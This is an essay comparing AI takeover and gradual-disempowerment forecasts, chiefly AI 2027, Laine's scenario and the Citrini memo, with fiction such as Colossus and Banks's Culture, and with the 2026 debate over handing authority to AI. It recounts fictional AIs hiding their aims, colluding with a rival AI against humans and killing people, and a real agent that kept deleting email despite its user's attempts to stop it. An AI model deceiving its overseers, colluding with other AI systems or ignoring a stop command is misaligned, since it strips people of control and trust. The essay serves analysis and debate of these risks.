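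In December Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it works through existing institutions. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for important decisions, but the authorities almost always grant it. American generals let it run weapons without human supervision because it warns them about Chinese weapons, while the Chinese AIs give their own generals the same warning. By late 2029 leaders still lead and managers still manage, which AI 2027 calls a "charade", and everyone else collects a luxurious basic income.

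The scenario therefore contains about two years of machine rule in which officials have only nominal authority, much as in Asimov. Then it becomes more like a robot revolt. In 2030 the ruling AI gets permission to build in the areas where people live. A few months later, because people are in its way, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons. Afterwards, bioengineered creatures, related to humans as corgis are to wolves, sit in office-like rooms on Earth, reading reports and approving of everything.

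In the other ending, which the AI Futures Project wrote second, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down, so only two members need to have changed sides. OpenBrain cuts the link between Agent-4's copies, questions them separately and catches them contradicting each other. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds models that reason in plain English. From then on, the full committee, including the President, has to approve any change to the AI's rules. This requirement gives the committee some control because its members can read the AI's reasoning.

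The danger in this ending comes from the committee. A few members fantasise about taking over the world, and in the scenario someone who secretly controlled the AI could run "a superficial democracy" by faking elections or manipulating the public. In 1950, Norbert Wiener likewise feared the people who would own a governing machine more than the machine itself.

### Two computers and one successor

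In the race ending, a joint successor called Consensus-1 replaces the American and Chinese AIs. The obvious precedent is D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, in which the American and Soviet defence computers unite and rule the world.

| Step | *Colossus* (1966) | *AI 2027*, race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Each superpower builds a computer to control its missiles | Two companies build AIs to do research, and their governments later arm them |
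| Contact | Colossus detects its Soviet counterpart and asks for a line to it | The Chinese AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and they agree to help each other against humans |
| What people see | Mathematics that the designers cannot follow | A peace treaty |
| Resistance | The governments cut the line | None, because the governments want the deal |
| Force | Missile launches make them restore it | None until 2030 |
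| Union | The two computers act as one | A new AI replaces both |
| Afterwards | The machine gives orders and promises to end war | The machine keeps its aims hidden, then kills nearly everyone |

In both plots, two rival superpowers have machines that understand each other better than their makers understand either of them, and peace between the countries leaves people with no machine on their side. Jones's leaders know within days that they have lost, but the leaders in *AI 2027* don't realize it and hold a ceremony to celebrate.

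The AI Futures Project also gives a reason for the merger that has no equivalent in the novel. Two countries that distrust each other need a treaty neither can break, and a jointly designed AI could enforce one. Suppose each country has 100 data centres and gradually switches them to the new AI. If one country backs out after switching 30, its remaining 70 would be up against those 30 and the other country's 100. Cheating gets harder as the exchange goes on. The scenario describes the inspections with the phrase "trust, but verify", a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan liked to use in nuclear arms talks.

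The only link to *Colossus* is resemblance. The race ending names no novel or film, and its most distinctive detail, the gradual exchange of hardware, suggests arms control as the source. Anyone who imagines two rival AIs also has to decide whether they fight or bargain. The authors may well know the story, which became a film in 1970, but nothing they have published connects it with Consensus-1.

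AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes some of the conditions that led to the merger in the original scenario. It gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind, because the real race looked closer at the start of 2026 than that scenario had assumed. One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project blog, objected to the idea of Consensus-1 as an impartial enforcer of a human-designed treaty. The reader thought it was an illusion that people would "remain the Admins".

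### Forty hours of meetings

Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, published in three parts in early 2025, is slower and much less violent. It assumes that researchers solve alignment. In the early 2030s, people still run companies and governments and make real strategic decisions, but each is "riding on a vast wave of AI supercognition", and they delegate more as the systems improve.

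In Laine's scenario, AI can eventually make every decision, yet people keep their jobs. According to Scott Alexander's summary, reproduced on the wiki page *L Rudolf L*, governments pass rules that require a human "in the loop", with safety as the excuse. People then work forty-hour weeks in useless meetings, where they tell each other what the AIs did and rubber-stamp it. Laine gives every office worker the kind of hollow job that machine-rule fiction usually gives to a president or a co-ordinator.

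Laine's scenario has no equivalent of December 2027, because nobody in it loses the right to refuse. A thousand people tell a thousand AIs what to do, and the AIs obey. But some instructions bring more power than others to the people who give them, and after many rounds whatever "propagates fastest" shapes the world.

Readers of *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* questioned this ending. One asked why it would matter that people no longer understood the world if their AIs were fully helpful. *Gradual Disempowerment* probably gives the best answer, which is that a loyal AI can carry out its owner's wishes but cannot change what competition rewards. Another reader thought many human values were compatible with fast growth, and that growing slightly faster would bring only a slight advantage. Laine called this a good point but expected more intelligence to make competition tighter. He could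 also imagine the opposite, in which somebody sets the world's values permanently.

People survive in the scenario largely because of how their rulers see themselves. American leaders think of themselves as lovers of freedom, and the Chinese Communist Party commits itself to ensuring that there will always be at least a billion Han Chinese. Laine drew support for this from Christopher Brown's *Moral Capital*, which he had been reading. Brown argues that early British opponents of slavery were moved less by the suffering of slaves than by the insult to Britain's idea of itself as a free country. In effect, national pride protects people in the scenario as the First Law does in Asimov's stories. It is a fragile replacement, since nobody can build pride into the next generation of rulers. One reader suggested adding a guarantee to the American constitution now, while it would be easier to get.

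Laine had already imagined an economy without people in his 2023 story, but he defended this scenario with history and economics. He and Luke Drago set out the economic argument in a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025): once AI removes the need for regular people in the economy, states and companies will have much less reason to look after them. They thank David Duvenaud for reviewing early drafts, which documents a connection to the gradual disempowerment paper. MATS, an AI safety training programme, describes the subject as "economic gradual disempowerment" in its profile *Luke Drago*.

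The essays make an argument rather than tell a dated story, but they describe the handover in order. One of their topics, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), is "pyramid replacement". A firm first stops hiring junior staff because AI can do their work, then lays off the layers above them as the systems improve. In this sequence, executives approve each round of cuts until the last one reaches them. People have the power to refuse only while the firm needs their work, so the youngest lose it first.

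### A recession with no customers

The most widely read scenario of early 2026, Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), came from investment analysts. It appeared on 22 February 2026 as a memo dated 30 June 2028, with the real date crossed out. In the memo, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and American shares have lost 38 percent of their value since October 2026. The writers explain how this happened, using invented headlines from Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times.

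Companies are the first to delegate to AI. In mid-2026 a procurement manager tells a software supplier that AI could replace its product, and gets a 30 percent discount. Software companies that lose income this way sack staff and spend the savings on AI. One typical company used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI. It now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI, so its total costs have fallen by $15 million. Its managers still approve every budget, but by late 2026 their only alternative to automating is, in the memo's words, to "sit still and die slower".

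Next, by early 2027, AI agents shop in the background without waiting for instructions. They compare every price, cancel forgotten subscriptions and use digital currencies to avoid the 2 to 3 percent fee on card payments. Critch's automated companies also abandoned banks for digital currencies, but for speed. Citrini Research says the agents "went looking for bigger paperclips", a joke about a well-known thought experiment in which an AI turns the world into paperclips. The writers knew some AI safety vocabulary, but this does not show that they had read Critch. A LessWrong post with the same title as the memo, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, introduced the analyst as an outsider to the forum's debates.

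Laine's and Alexander's readers had asked who would buy the goods in an automated economy. In the memo, nobody does. Machines spend nothing on holidays or restaurant meals, and the office workers who used to buy them have lost their jobs, so output grows while consumer businesses fail. A product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. Defaults spread from software companies to life insurers, and people begin to doubt whether borrowers with excellent credit can repay their mortgages.

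In the memo's version of 2028, Congress is still arguing over what to do, and its votes still matter. The government is short of money because its income is "essentially a tax on human time", and receipts are 12 percent below projections. Kulveit and colleagues also started from the state's dependence on taxpayers, but they expected the state to become rich and stop needing them. One bill in the memo would tax AI computing to pay for help to displaced workers. That would relieve the crisis, but it would also give the government an income that does not depend on its citizens having jobs, which would bring it closer to the state Kulveit and colleagues expected.

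The critics mostly attacked the economics. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported that the trading firm accused the memo of ignoring macroeconomic fundamentals. Bloch (2026), in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, copied the memo's format and both dates but opened with unemployment at 3.1 percent. Bloch argues that people have predicted this kind of collapse for two centuries and have been wrong every time. The original memo includes a reply to this objection, which is that earlier technologies created jobs only people could do, whereas AI keeps improving at whatever displaced workers might turn to next.

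A reader who worked on AI at a large technology company commented under the Citrini Research memo that AI was nowhere near able to replace most business software. He thought this hardly mattered to the discount, because the salesman only has to believe that the customer believes it can. If he is right, belief in AI can cost a company money before the technology works, which is close to Jedlička's idea of a social singularity.

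### Disaster through incompetence

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, argues that scenarios overestimate human competence, and that most need an extremely clever machine because they are about whether a superintelligence could defeat a reasonably competent civilisation. The post considers what a moderately clever AI could do to a civilisation that makes stupid mistakes.

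Its examples are real. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed the sign of a reward, so training favoured the sexually explicit text that human graders had marked down. The staff were asleep and found out after training had finished. At Meta, an alignment director gave an AI agent access to her email. It began deleting messages and kept going despite her attempts to stop it, so she had to run to her computer.

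The post argues for writing such scenarios and has no dates of its own, but it suggests who would give way. A minister tells a laboratory to switch off its safety filters because they hurt industry. A company drops a safety technique that would add 2 percent to its costs. Other people openly help a dangerous AI because they find it exciting or profitable. All of these people could refuse throughout, and the disaster happens because they are busy or have been talked out of refusing.

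A commenter replied that a weaker AI would also be less likely to kill everyone, and might instead fill the internet with so many scams and so much faulty code that AI research stopped. Another pointed out that Kokotajlo does not consider the American government in *AI 2027* competent either.

This is also the only one of these texts that openly takes a story as a model. It asks readers to imagine *Survival without dignity*, a comic short story by Laine, without the luck that keeps everyone alive. The post borrows the story's tone and muddle and changes only the ending. In the story, AIs need American visas, which require an interview in person, so companies invent good walking robots. The robots print themselves new fingerprints outside the embassy in Abu Dhabi and go back in for the next interview, though the annual visa limit still applies to them. The joke also reverses nominal authority,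 since the machines still have to queue for officials who understand very little.

### What a date brings back

Forecasters who write dated stories have learned the form largely from each other. *The next decades might be wild*, an earlier LessWrong scenario, cites Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", and a workshop on writing short AI stories as its inspiration. In a note added in April 2023, its author predicts that an AI will in effect run a company like Google, though perhaps "not legally". One reader of *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* called it an excellent successor to the same 2021 forecast.

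Writers who date their forecasts have to supply characters and choose a turning point. Christiano's 2019 essay has "military leaders", but *AI 2027* has a President who is used to flatterers betraying him and wonders whether the AIs are doing the same. Christiano thought there might be no moment when everyone agreed that something was wrong, whereas Citrini Research calls one quarterly report from Mastercard "the point of no return". The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, a method that almost guarantees scenes, and started again many times until the result seemed plausible.

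Specific details can be useful because readers can check them. In Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, robot factories on Mars are on course to cover the planet by 2055. One reader calculated that a square mile of factories, doubling every year, would cover Mars's roughly 55 million square miles in about 26 years. The reader accepted the arithmetic but thought advanced robots would double much faster, perhaps as fast as grass. This turned a vague disagreement about the power of superintelligence into one about a growth rate.

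But nobody can check a precise detail like the committee's 6–4 vote in the same way, and Bostrom's good-story bias gives a reason to distrust it. The close vote makes the branching point feel like a near miss. A 10–0 vote would be duller but, with China two months behind, perhaps more likely.

A dated story doesn't need a hidden plan, and Laine and Citrini Research tell theirs without one. In *AI 2027*, the plan comes from the AI Futures Project's theory about training. In this theory, training favours habits such as gaining knowledge and acquiring resources, which begin as ways to do a task and gradually become goals. The copies of Agent-4 then act together to protect their influence, for much the same reasons that human organisations do. Unlike Asimov's Machines, whose plan came from a law their makers had built in, Agent-4 has a plan because its makers' rules failed to take hold.

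### "It sounds like science fiction"

People who dislike these forecasts often call them fiction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the Citrini memo was the first "self-published work of fiction" to help push the market down. Lichtenberg called it "financial fiction". A personal blog, *Deep Dive · AI & National Security*, classes the events of *AI 2027* as "vivid fiction to make a point", useful as a thought experiment but not as news.

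The writers expected this criticism. In the preface, they call the memo a scenario, not a prediction, and deny that it is "AI doomer fan-fiction". Calling it a scenario is a modest defence, because events can't disprove a text that makes no predictions.

The AI Futures Project says its goal is "predictive accuracy", while admitting that this is as impossible as predicting a third world war. It compares the work to American military exercises about Taiwan, which are worth doing even if no war follows the script. It also points to Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, which got many things wrong but, more than a year before ChatGPT, predicted limits on chip exports and $100 million training runs. The scenario itself includes a reply to the charge that it is science fiction. Its politicians underestimate AI partly because "it sounds like science fiction", but a few months later such things "keep happening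 in real life".

That answer works against anyone who rejects a forecast only because of how it sounds, but it does not make the forecast true. A good record on the next few years is also weak evidence about the years after superintelligence. *AI 2027* makes a similar point. It says its account up to 2026 is much better grounded because it extends existing trends, and it compares forecasting the later part to guessing the moves of a far stronger chess player. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, also helped write the scenario. The prediction was still correct, though it belongs to the better-grounded part.

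The AI Futures Project thinks tropes from science fiction sometimes turn up in the behaviour of AI, because language models learn to predict text by imitating many kinds of author, including novelists. If this is right, stories about machine rule could influence the future even if no forecaster had read them.

### The dates move

The year in the title was not the group's central estimate even at publication. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median forecast of 2030 for an AI that could do all of a leading company's coding. In July 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed its forecast for that step a year and a half later, but still considered 2027 a serious possibility. That November it added a note saying it did not know exactly when human-level AI would arrive.

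In the scenario, AI overtakes the best human AI researchers in August 2027 and the best humans at every mental task in December. The authors thought progress that year could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. If just the four months between those two milestones ran five times slower, they would take twenty months, and superintelligence would arrive in April 2029.

The political events are less certain than the technical ones. If superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a 10 percent chance of then leading to a merger like Consensus-1, the merger has only a 5 percent chance of happening this way. Such an early arrival would also be hard to reconcile with slower scenarios such as Laine's, in which people still make the real strategic decisions in the early 2030s, several years after AI would have passed the best experts.

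The group has also used a scenario, Plan A, to make a recommendation. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wanted to delay superintelligence to 2040. Astral Codex Ten called Plan A "a wish list" and said it was not another prediction. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* was never a plan, although its hopeful tone made it easy to read as one.

### Hammer Co.

By October 2026 the idea of gradual disempowerment had reached a general audience. CBS News asked readers to imagine running a hammer factory, Hammer Co. The owner has known the workers' families for years but fires everyone because a rival has bought Hammer Bots. The owner still owns the company and signs the dismissals, but lost the ability to refuse when the rival placed its order.

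This is the argument of *The Book of the Machines*, in which a man who neglects the newest machine falls behind and may be ruined. CBS News doesn't mention any story, so the link is only a resemblance. CBS News then moves from the economy to skills and asks how long it would take people to forget the finer points of making hammers. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, adds that if the machines went wrong, no human could fix them. Likewise, no one could repair Forster's Mending Apparatus when it failed.

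This path ends with people as "thoughtless 'approvers'". The term fits the officials in *AI 2027* and the creatures that replace them, and it fits Laine's office workers even better. Mitchell's remedy, which she calls "strategic friction", is to keep people involved at planned points in the work. Laine's scenario shows how that involvement could become a ritual. A checkpoint is a real check only if the person there understands the work well enough to reject it, and Mitchell's concern about lost skills suggests that this would become less likely over time.

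The CBS News version is easy to follow because it describes one factory and one decision. It has the reader imagine the same thing happening at every company, but does not address who would then have the wages to buy hammers. It also gives no date, although it includes a warning that "gradual" does not mean far in the future.

### The nine assumptions

The three scenarios that follow events year by year differ from each other more than the gradual ones did.

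| Assumption | *AI 2027*, race ending | *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* | Citrini Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine governs | Yes, from 2029 | No | No |
| It has a plan | Yes, a hidden one | No, competition decides | No |
| Built-in rules bind it | No | Mostly, since AIs obey their users | Agents follow their users' preferences |
| It is competent | Extremely | Yes | Yes |
| The handover was chosen and legal | Mostly, though officials are deceived | Yes | Yes, under pressure from rivals |
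| Officials stay in post | Until 2030 | Yes, along with office workers | Yes, and they still have power |
| People are comfortable | Until 2030 | Mostly | No |
| Someone discovers the truth | Researchers suspect it and a Chinese AI knows | There is no secret | Everyone, after the crash |
| Technology stands still | No | No | No |

*AI 2027* is the closest to the fiction because it brings back the single ruler and the plan, which Christiano, Critch and Kulveit's group had dropped. In "The Evitable Conflict", Susan Calvin works out what the Machines are doing and explains it to the Co-ordinator, but in *AI 2027* only DeepCent's AI fully understands Agent-5, and it uses the knowledge to get a better deal for itself.

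The Citrini memo drops the assumption that people will be comfortable, which nearly all the other scenarios keep for at least a while. Its displaced workers blockade AI companies' offices in San Francisco for three weeks, so it also includes the protesters that Jedlička found missing from other scenarios. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* weakens the assumption that the machines and the people in charge of them are competent.

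## The hope for kind machine rulers, from Banks's novels to the disputes of 2026

Few people in those forecasts want machines to rule them, but people in another line of fiction do, and some of that fiction's keenest readers build AI. Asimov's Susan Calvin thought the Machines' control might be wonderful but could not say what life under it would be like. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks described such a life at length in ten novels about a civilisation called the Culture, published between 1987 and 2012, according to Metavert's *Iain Banks*.

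### Minds and their passengers

The Culture's thirty trillion people live mostly on spaceships and on artificial rings about three million kilometres across. AIs called Minds, far more intelligent than any human, run the ships and many of the rings. People have no money and no need to work, and most live for 350 to 400 years. Banks explains in *A few notes on The Culture* that the ships do not need a human crew, so the humans aboard have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

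Anyone in the Culture can propose a ballot on any subject, and every human or machine with a reasonable claim to be affected can vote. A machine then usually carries out the decision, while humans take turns as liaison officers. Banks calls the levers of power "extremely widely distributed, and very short". Passengers might ask for a detour to watch a supernova, and even the most arrogant ship will at least pretend to listen.

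Ships and habitats voted separately on a more serious question, whether to go to war with a civilisation called the Idirans. The minority declared itself neutral and split from the rest. But the encyclopedia entry *The Culture* points out that the novels show few humans taking part in high-level decisions, and that some characters suspect the Minds of quietly steering the votes.

Banks gives the Minds no equivalent of Asimov's First Law. AIs design new AIs to enjoy existence and to want to understand things, and the few that turn out badly can accept a redesign, a smaller role or exile. The Culture has no laws for humans either. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", which follows him for life to make sure he never kills again. People are therefore safe only because most Minds are decent and can deal with any that are not. In a 2010 interview that Kattullus quotes in *The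 Culture represents the place we might hope to get to*, Banks hoped that humans might invent AIs "smarter and more decent than we are".

### The Quiet War

Banks wrote little about how the Culture was founded. The English science fiction writer Neal Asher says more in his Polity novels about how machines came to power. In them, a hierarchy of AIs, headed by one called Earth Central, rules a rich and orderly human civilisation and deals coldly with anyone who breaks its rules.

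In *Brass Man* (2005), Asher calls the takeover the Quiet War, but says "war" is too dramatic a word for "a slow usurpation of human political and military power". People had always despised their politicians and soon noticed that the AIs did the job better, and by then they were too comfortable to start a revolution.

Asher's account has almost the same steps as the scenarios of gradual disempowerment, but his citizens benefit. No document connects his account to those scenarios. The journalist Ezra Klein described a similar bargain in The New York Times in October 2026, according to Fakti, a Bulgarian news site. People would get cheap energy, new medicines and entertainment, but lose their leading role in manufacturing, science and government.

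### "Amputation of Destiny"

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against treating novels as evidence. A year later, he wrote about the Culture in *Amputation of Destiny* (Yudkowsky, 2008). This was consistent with his warning, because he uses Banks's books to ask what people should want rather than to predict what will happen.

His main complaint is that the Minds take over as the main characters. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children are supposed to be the heroes of that book, but Aslan raises the army and defeats the White Witch, so the children are "just along for the ride".

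Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine having everything the Culture offers, including long lives and wealth, without any Minds nearby. He expects most people to prefer that. An imaginary opponent objects that nobody could keep the wealth without the Minds. Yudkowsky answers that the opponent has conceded that the Minds are a necessary evil.

In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the first of the Culture novels, Banks writes that the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within is the urge not to feel useless. Its citizens satisfy that urge through Contact, an organisation that helps less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky objects that the Minds "don't need the humans, and yet the humans need to be needed". He thinks Contact fails to meet this need because a Mind could do the same good works better and faster, and because one day there might be nobody left to rescue.

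He would rather people grew more intelligent at a comfortable pace, perhaps until they became Minds themselves, and then decided together what to do with the galaxy. He still wants superintelligence, but he wants the first one to have no feelings or personhood, so that it can help people without becoming a character in their story.

That is the weakest part of his proposal. A machine without feelings could still do everything better than people can, so human effort would be just as unnecessary. One commenter also pointed out that somebody would want to become a Mind immediately and would then overshadow everyone else.

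### In defence of the Culture

Another commenter argued that humans do need the Minds, because every civilisation so far has produced people who wanted to rule the others, and the Minds are strong enough to stop them. In Banks's novels, would-be emperors end up playing elaborate games, and if one leaves to conquer a backward planet, Contact follows him and prevents it.

This is probably the best defence of the Culture, especially given that most people have very little influence over history today. A nurse in Leeds does not steer civilisation, and she has to pay rent and may get ill. In the Culture she would give up a share of collective power that she had hardly ever used, and she would decide almost everything about her own life, including whether to leave.

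But the nurse and her neighbours can now remove a government that turns against them, whereas in the Culture they could only hope that other Minds would intervene. The blog post *the culture novels as a dystopia* argues that the Minds' control is absolute and that they treat humans as pets. The New Atlantis' *ambiguous utopia 2* finds a gap between Banks's statements about how "nice" the Culture is and the hidden cruelties in his plots, which suggests that he was less sure about his utopia than some of his admirers are.

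The commenter who wanted protection from conquerors also thought Minds might keep people around as trading partners, for the same reason some economists expect people always to find some work.

Somebody replied with an example in which a Mind can turn one unit of resources into 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, and a human can turn the same unit into one widget or one gadget. With one unit each, two Minds can make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, while a Mind and a human can make only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. If humans and Minds need the same resources, a Mind that cares only about output will replace the human. Trade therefore does not protect people in this case, and they have to rely on the Minds' kindness.

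### Amodei's title and his last page

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024. The essay describes what powerful AI could do for medicine, poverty, government and work in the five to ten years after it arrives. Its title comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan, "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", in which computers free people from work and return them to nature.

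It is not obvious how seriously Brautigan meant the poem, which he interrupts with "(it has to be!)". North (2025), in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace"*, thought Amodei's title was either lightly ironic or a sign of "deep dreaminess". The blog post *machina deus* took it more seriously and saw the essay as expressing a longing to submit to gods.

Amodei admits to being a science fiction fan and names one book, Banks's *The Player of Games* (1988), as EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* points out. In the novel, a champion game-player from the Culture travels to a cruel empire that chooses its ruler through a vast, complicated game. People play it in ways that reflect their politics, and the visitor beats the emperor.

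Amodei uses this to argue that decent values tend to win. In a passage that *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024) quotes, he calls the Culture's values a winning strategy because they are "the sum of a million small decisions that have clear moral force". He does not praise the Minds here, but in the novel they choose the player, trick him into going and hide the purpose of his victory, which they use to bring down the empire. A reader worried about humans holding authority in name only could draw a very different lesson from the same plot.

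This is stated influence, because Amodei names both the poem's machines and the novel. It does not extend far into his forecasts, which he bases on his own knowledge of biology and AI. He comes closest to machine rule when he discusses the economy. As one possibility among several, he suggests that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", a judgement that could derive from human values. Elsewhere in the essay, he describes AI helping citizens find compromises while people still make the political decisions.

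### Musk and HAL

Elon Musk has credited Banks more openly. In 2018 he called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", a remark that Boucher and McAvan (2026) quote in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*. His family office is called Excession, after another Culture novel, and SpaceX named two of its floating rocket-landing platforms after ships in *The Player of Games*.

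In July 2026 Musk gave an interview to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist. The historian Niall Ferguson wrote in The Free Press the following month that Musk had explicitly acknowledged taking his ideas about the impact of AI from Banks. That is Ferguson's wording, but the rest of the interview is consistent with it. The Economist's article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *Elon Musk’s vision of the future*, reports Musk's prediction that robots would produce such abundance that money would become meaningless. Il Foglio's *Elon Musk’s version* (2026), an AI-written summary, adds that he expected humans would no longer be in charge, since chimpanzees could not lead a civilisation more intelligent than themselves.

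Musk's plan for keeping people safe also resembles Banks's fiction. Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026, in Chinese) reports that in October he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that AI should seek the truth and be curious about the universe. Musk hopes a curious AI would find human civilisation worth keeping. Banks's Minds are likewise designed to want to understand things.

On that occasion, however, Musk cited Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In his retelling, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, has orders to deliver the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them. HAL decides to kill the crew and deliver their bodies, which satisfies both orders. Musk uses this to argue that nobody should train an AI to believe contradictory things.

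Boucher and McAvan list other admirers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the series the best picture of a future with human-level AI, Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his book club, and Jeff Bezos wanted to put the Culture on television. The two critics find this odd because Banks was a socialist who disliked the very rich. They argue that the novels give technology leaders a ready-made way to justify a society in which superintelligent systems govern and politics disappears. They don't claim that the books determined what anyone built, and admiration for the books would not be enough to show that.

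### When kind machines compete

These hopeful futures keep the competent machines and comfortable people of the older stories, but replace the built-in rule that Asimov relied on with kindness. Writers on gradual disempowerment accept that the machines will be competent and expect people to stay comfortable for a while. They do not rely on kindness, because they think even obedient AI could leave people powerless if competition rewards whoever stops listening to them.

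Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in a lecture at Harvard in the autumn of 2026 that people could lose control of their future even if the machines were kind. He adapted the lecture as *The Silent Consensus*. In his scenario, as in Critch's production web, human managers step aside because they only slow their companies down. Once this has happened everywhere, the machines might still hold people in high regard and share their wealth with them, but people would have lost their primacy.

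In another essay, *These Parchment Barriers*, Ball quotes the philosopher David Hume's remark that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. Ball thinks this may stop being true, for much the same reasons as Kulveit and colleagues.

Banks had his own answer to competition. He disliked markets for much the same reason as Kulveit and colleagues distrust them. He called the market a "crude and essentially blind system" that cannot distinguish an idle resource from a suffering person. He therefore gave the Culture a planned economy so complete that it is hardly a separate part of life. He also thought an intelligent machine would find it boring to fill the universe with copies of itself, and he expected any machine that tried to lose to others with "a more rounded wit".

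Bostrom argued in 2002 that minds that spend nothing on play would outgrow and eventually displace minds that do. In the Culture, the playful minds are also the strongest, which Banks could simply decide as a novelist. A planner hoping to create the Culture would have to make sure that kind machines got ahead early and stayed ahead, while companies and countries were still competing.

### The dispute of November 2026

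On 25 November 2026 Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report, Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, relied on people familiar with internal discussions. It also described an old company slide whose "vision for a better world" was a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

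Mills also cited several remarks by Amodei. In a February interview with The New York Times, he had favoured handing decisions to AI where lives and safety were at stake, and said society would need time to adjust. In 2024 he had imagined AI systems leading research groups and giving orders to humans. She also noted that he had said people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

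Amodei replied the same day in a long post on X, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He said it was absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. For thousands of years, he wrote, supporters of autocracy have claimed that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but thought people should reject autocracy even if it were true. He wrote that the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". Axios stood by its story, according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

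He objects to unelected rulers however well they govern, so his reply would rule out the Culture as well as a cruel machine. It would also rule out Asimov's Machines, which make better decisions than their human deputies.

Amodei then argued that letting an AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program is different from letting it run the world. He thought automating such tasks could save many lives but might need to slow down where it destroyed jobs, and he did not expect it to be safe for his company's model, Claude, to build its successors without meaningful human supervision.

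The distinction is clear for cancer drugs but much less clear for a national budget. Asimov's Machines govern the world just by calculating how much steel and food each region should produce. The state that Kulveit and colleagues describe could likewise hand over its work one task at a time, without ever voting to be ruled by AI. Such tasks have added up quickly at Anthropic, which said in its stock market filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

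Earlier in November, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". But he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were, as Nash reports in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’*.

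On the main question, the three men agree in public. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning and said they repeated slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sided with Amodei. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Axios had been uncharitable to Amodei, but he also criticized the industry, arguing in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies know a handover is unwanted and have no better plan.

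In late November, OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. It therefore proposed limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as human abilities grow. Yudkowsky had made a similar suggestion in 2008, that people should grow up before sharing their world with Minds, but no document connects the two.

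None of the main parties is known to have named a story during the dispute. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, cited the Book of Genesis, in which God gives people dominion over the Earth. Musk reposted Amodei's statement with the word "Interesting". He had recently repeated an old prediction that superintelligence would leave humans "like pet Labradors", which sounds like Banks's passengers and pets, though he did not mention Banks. In his post, Amodei appealed to history and to his own essays, including "Machines of Loving Grace", which links the post indirectly to Brautigan and Banks, but he cited that essay for its section on democracy.
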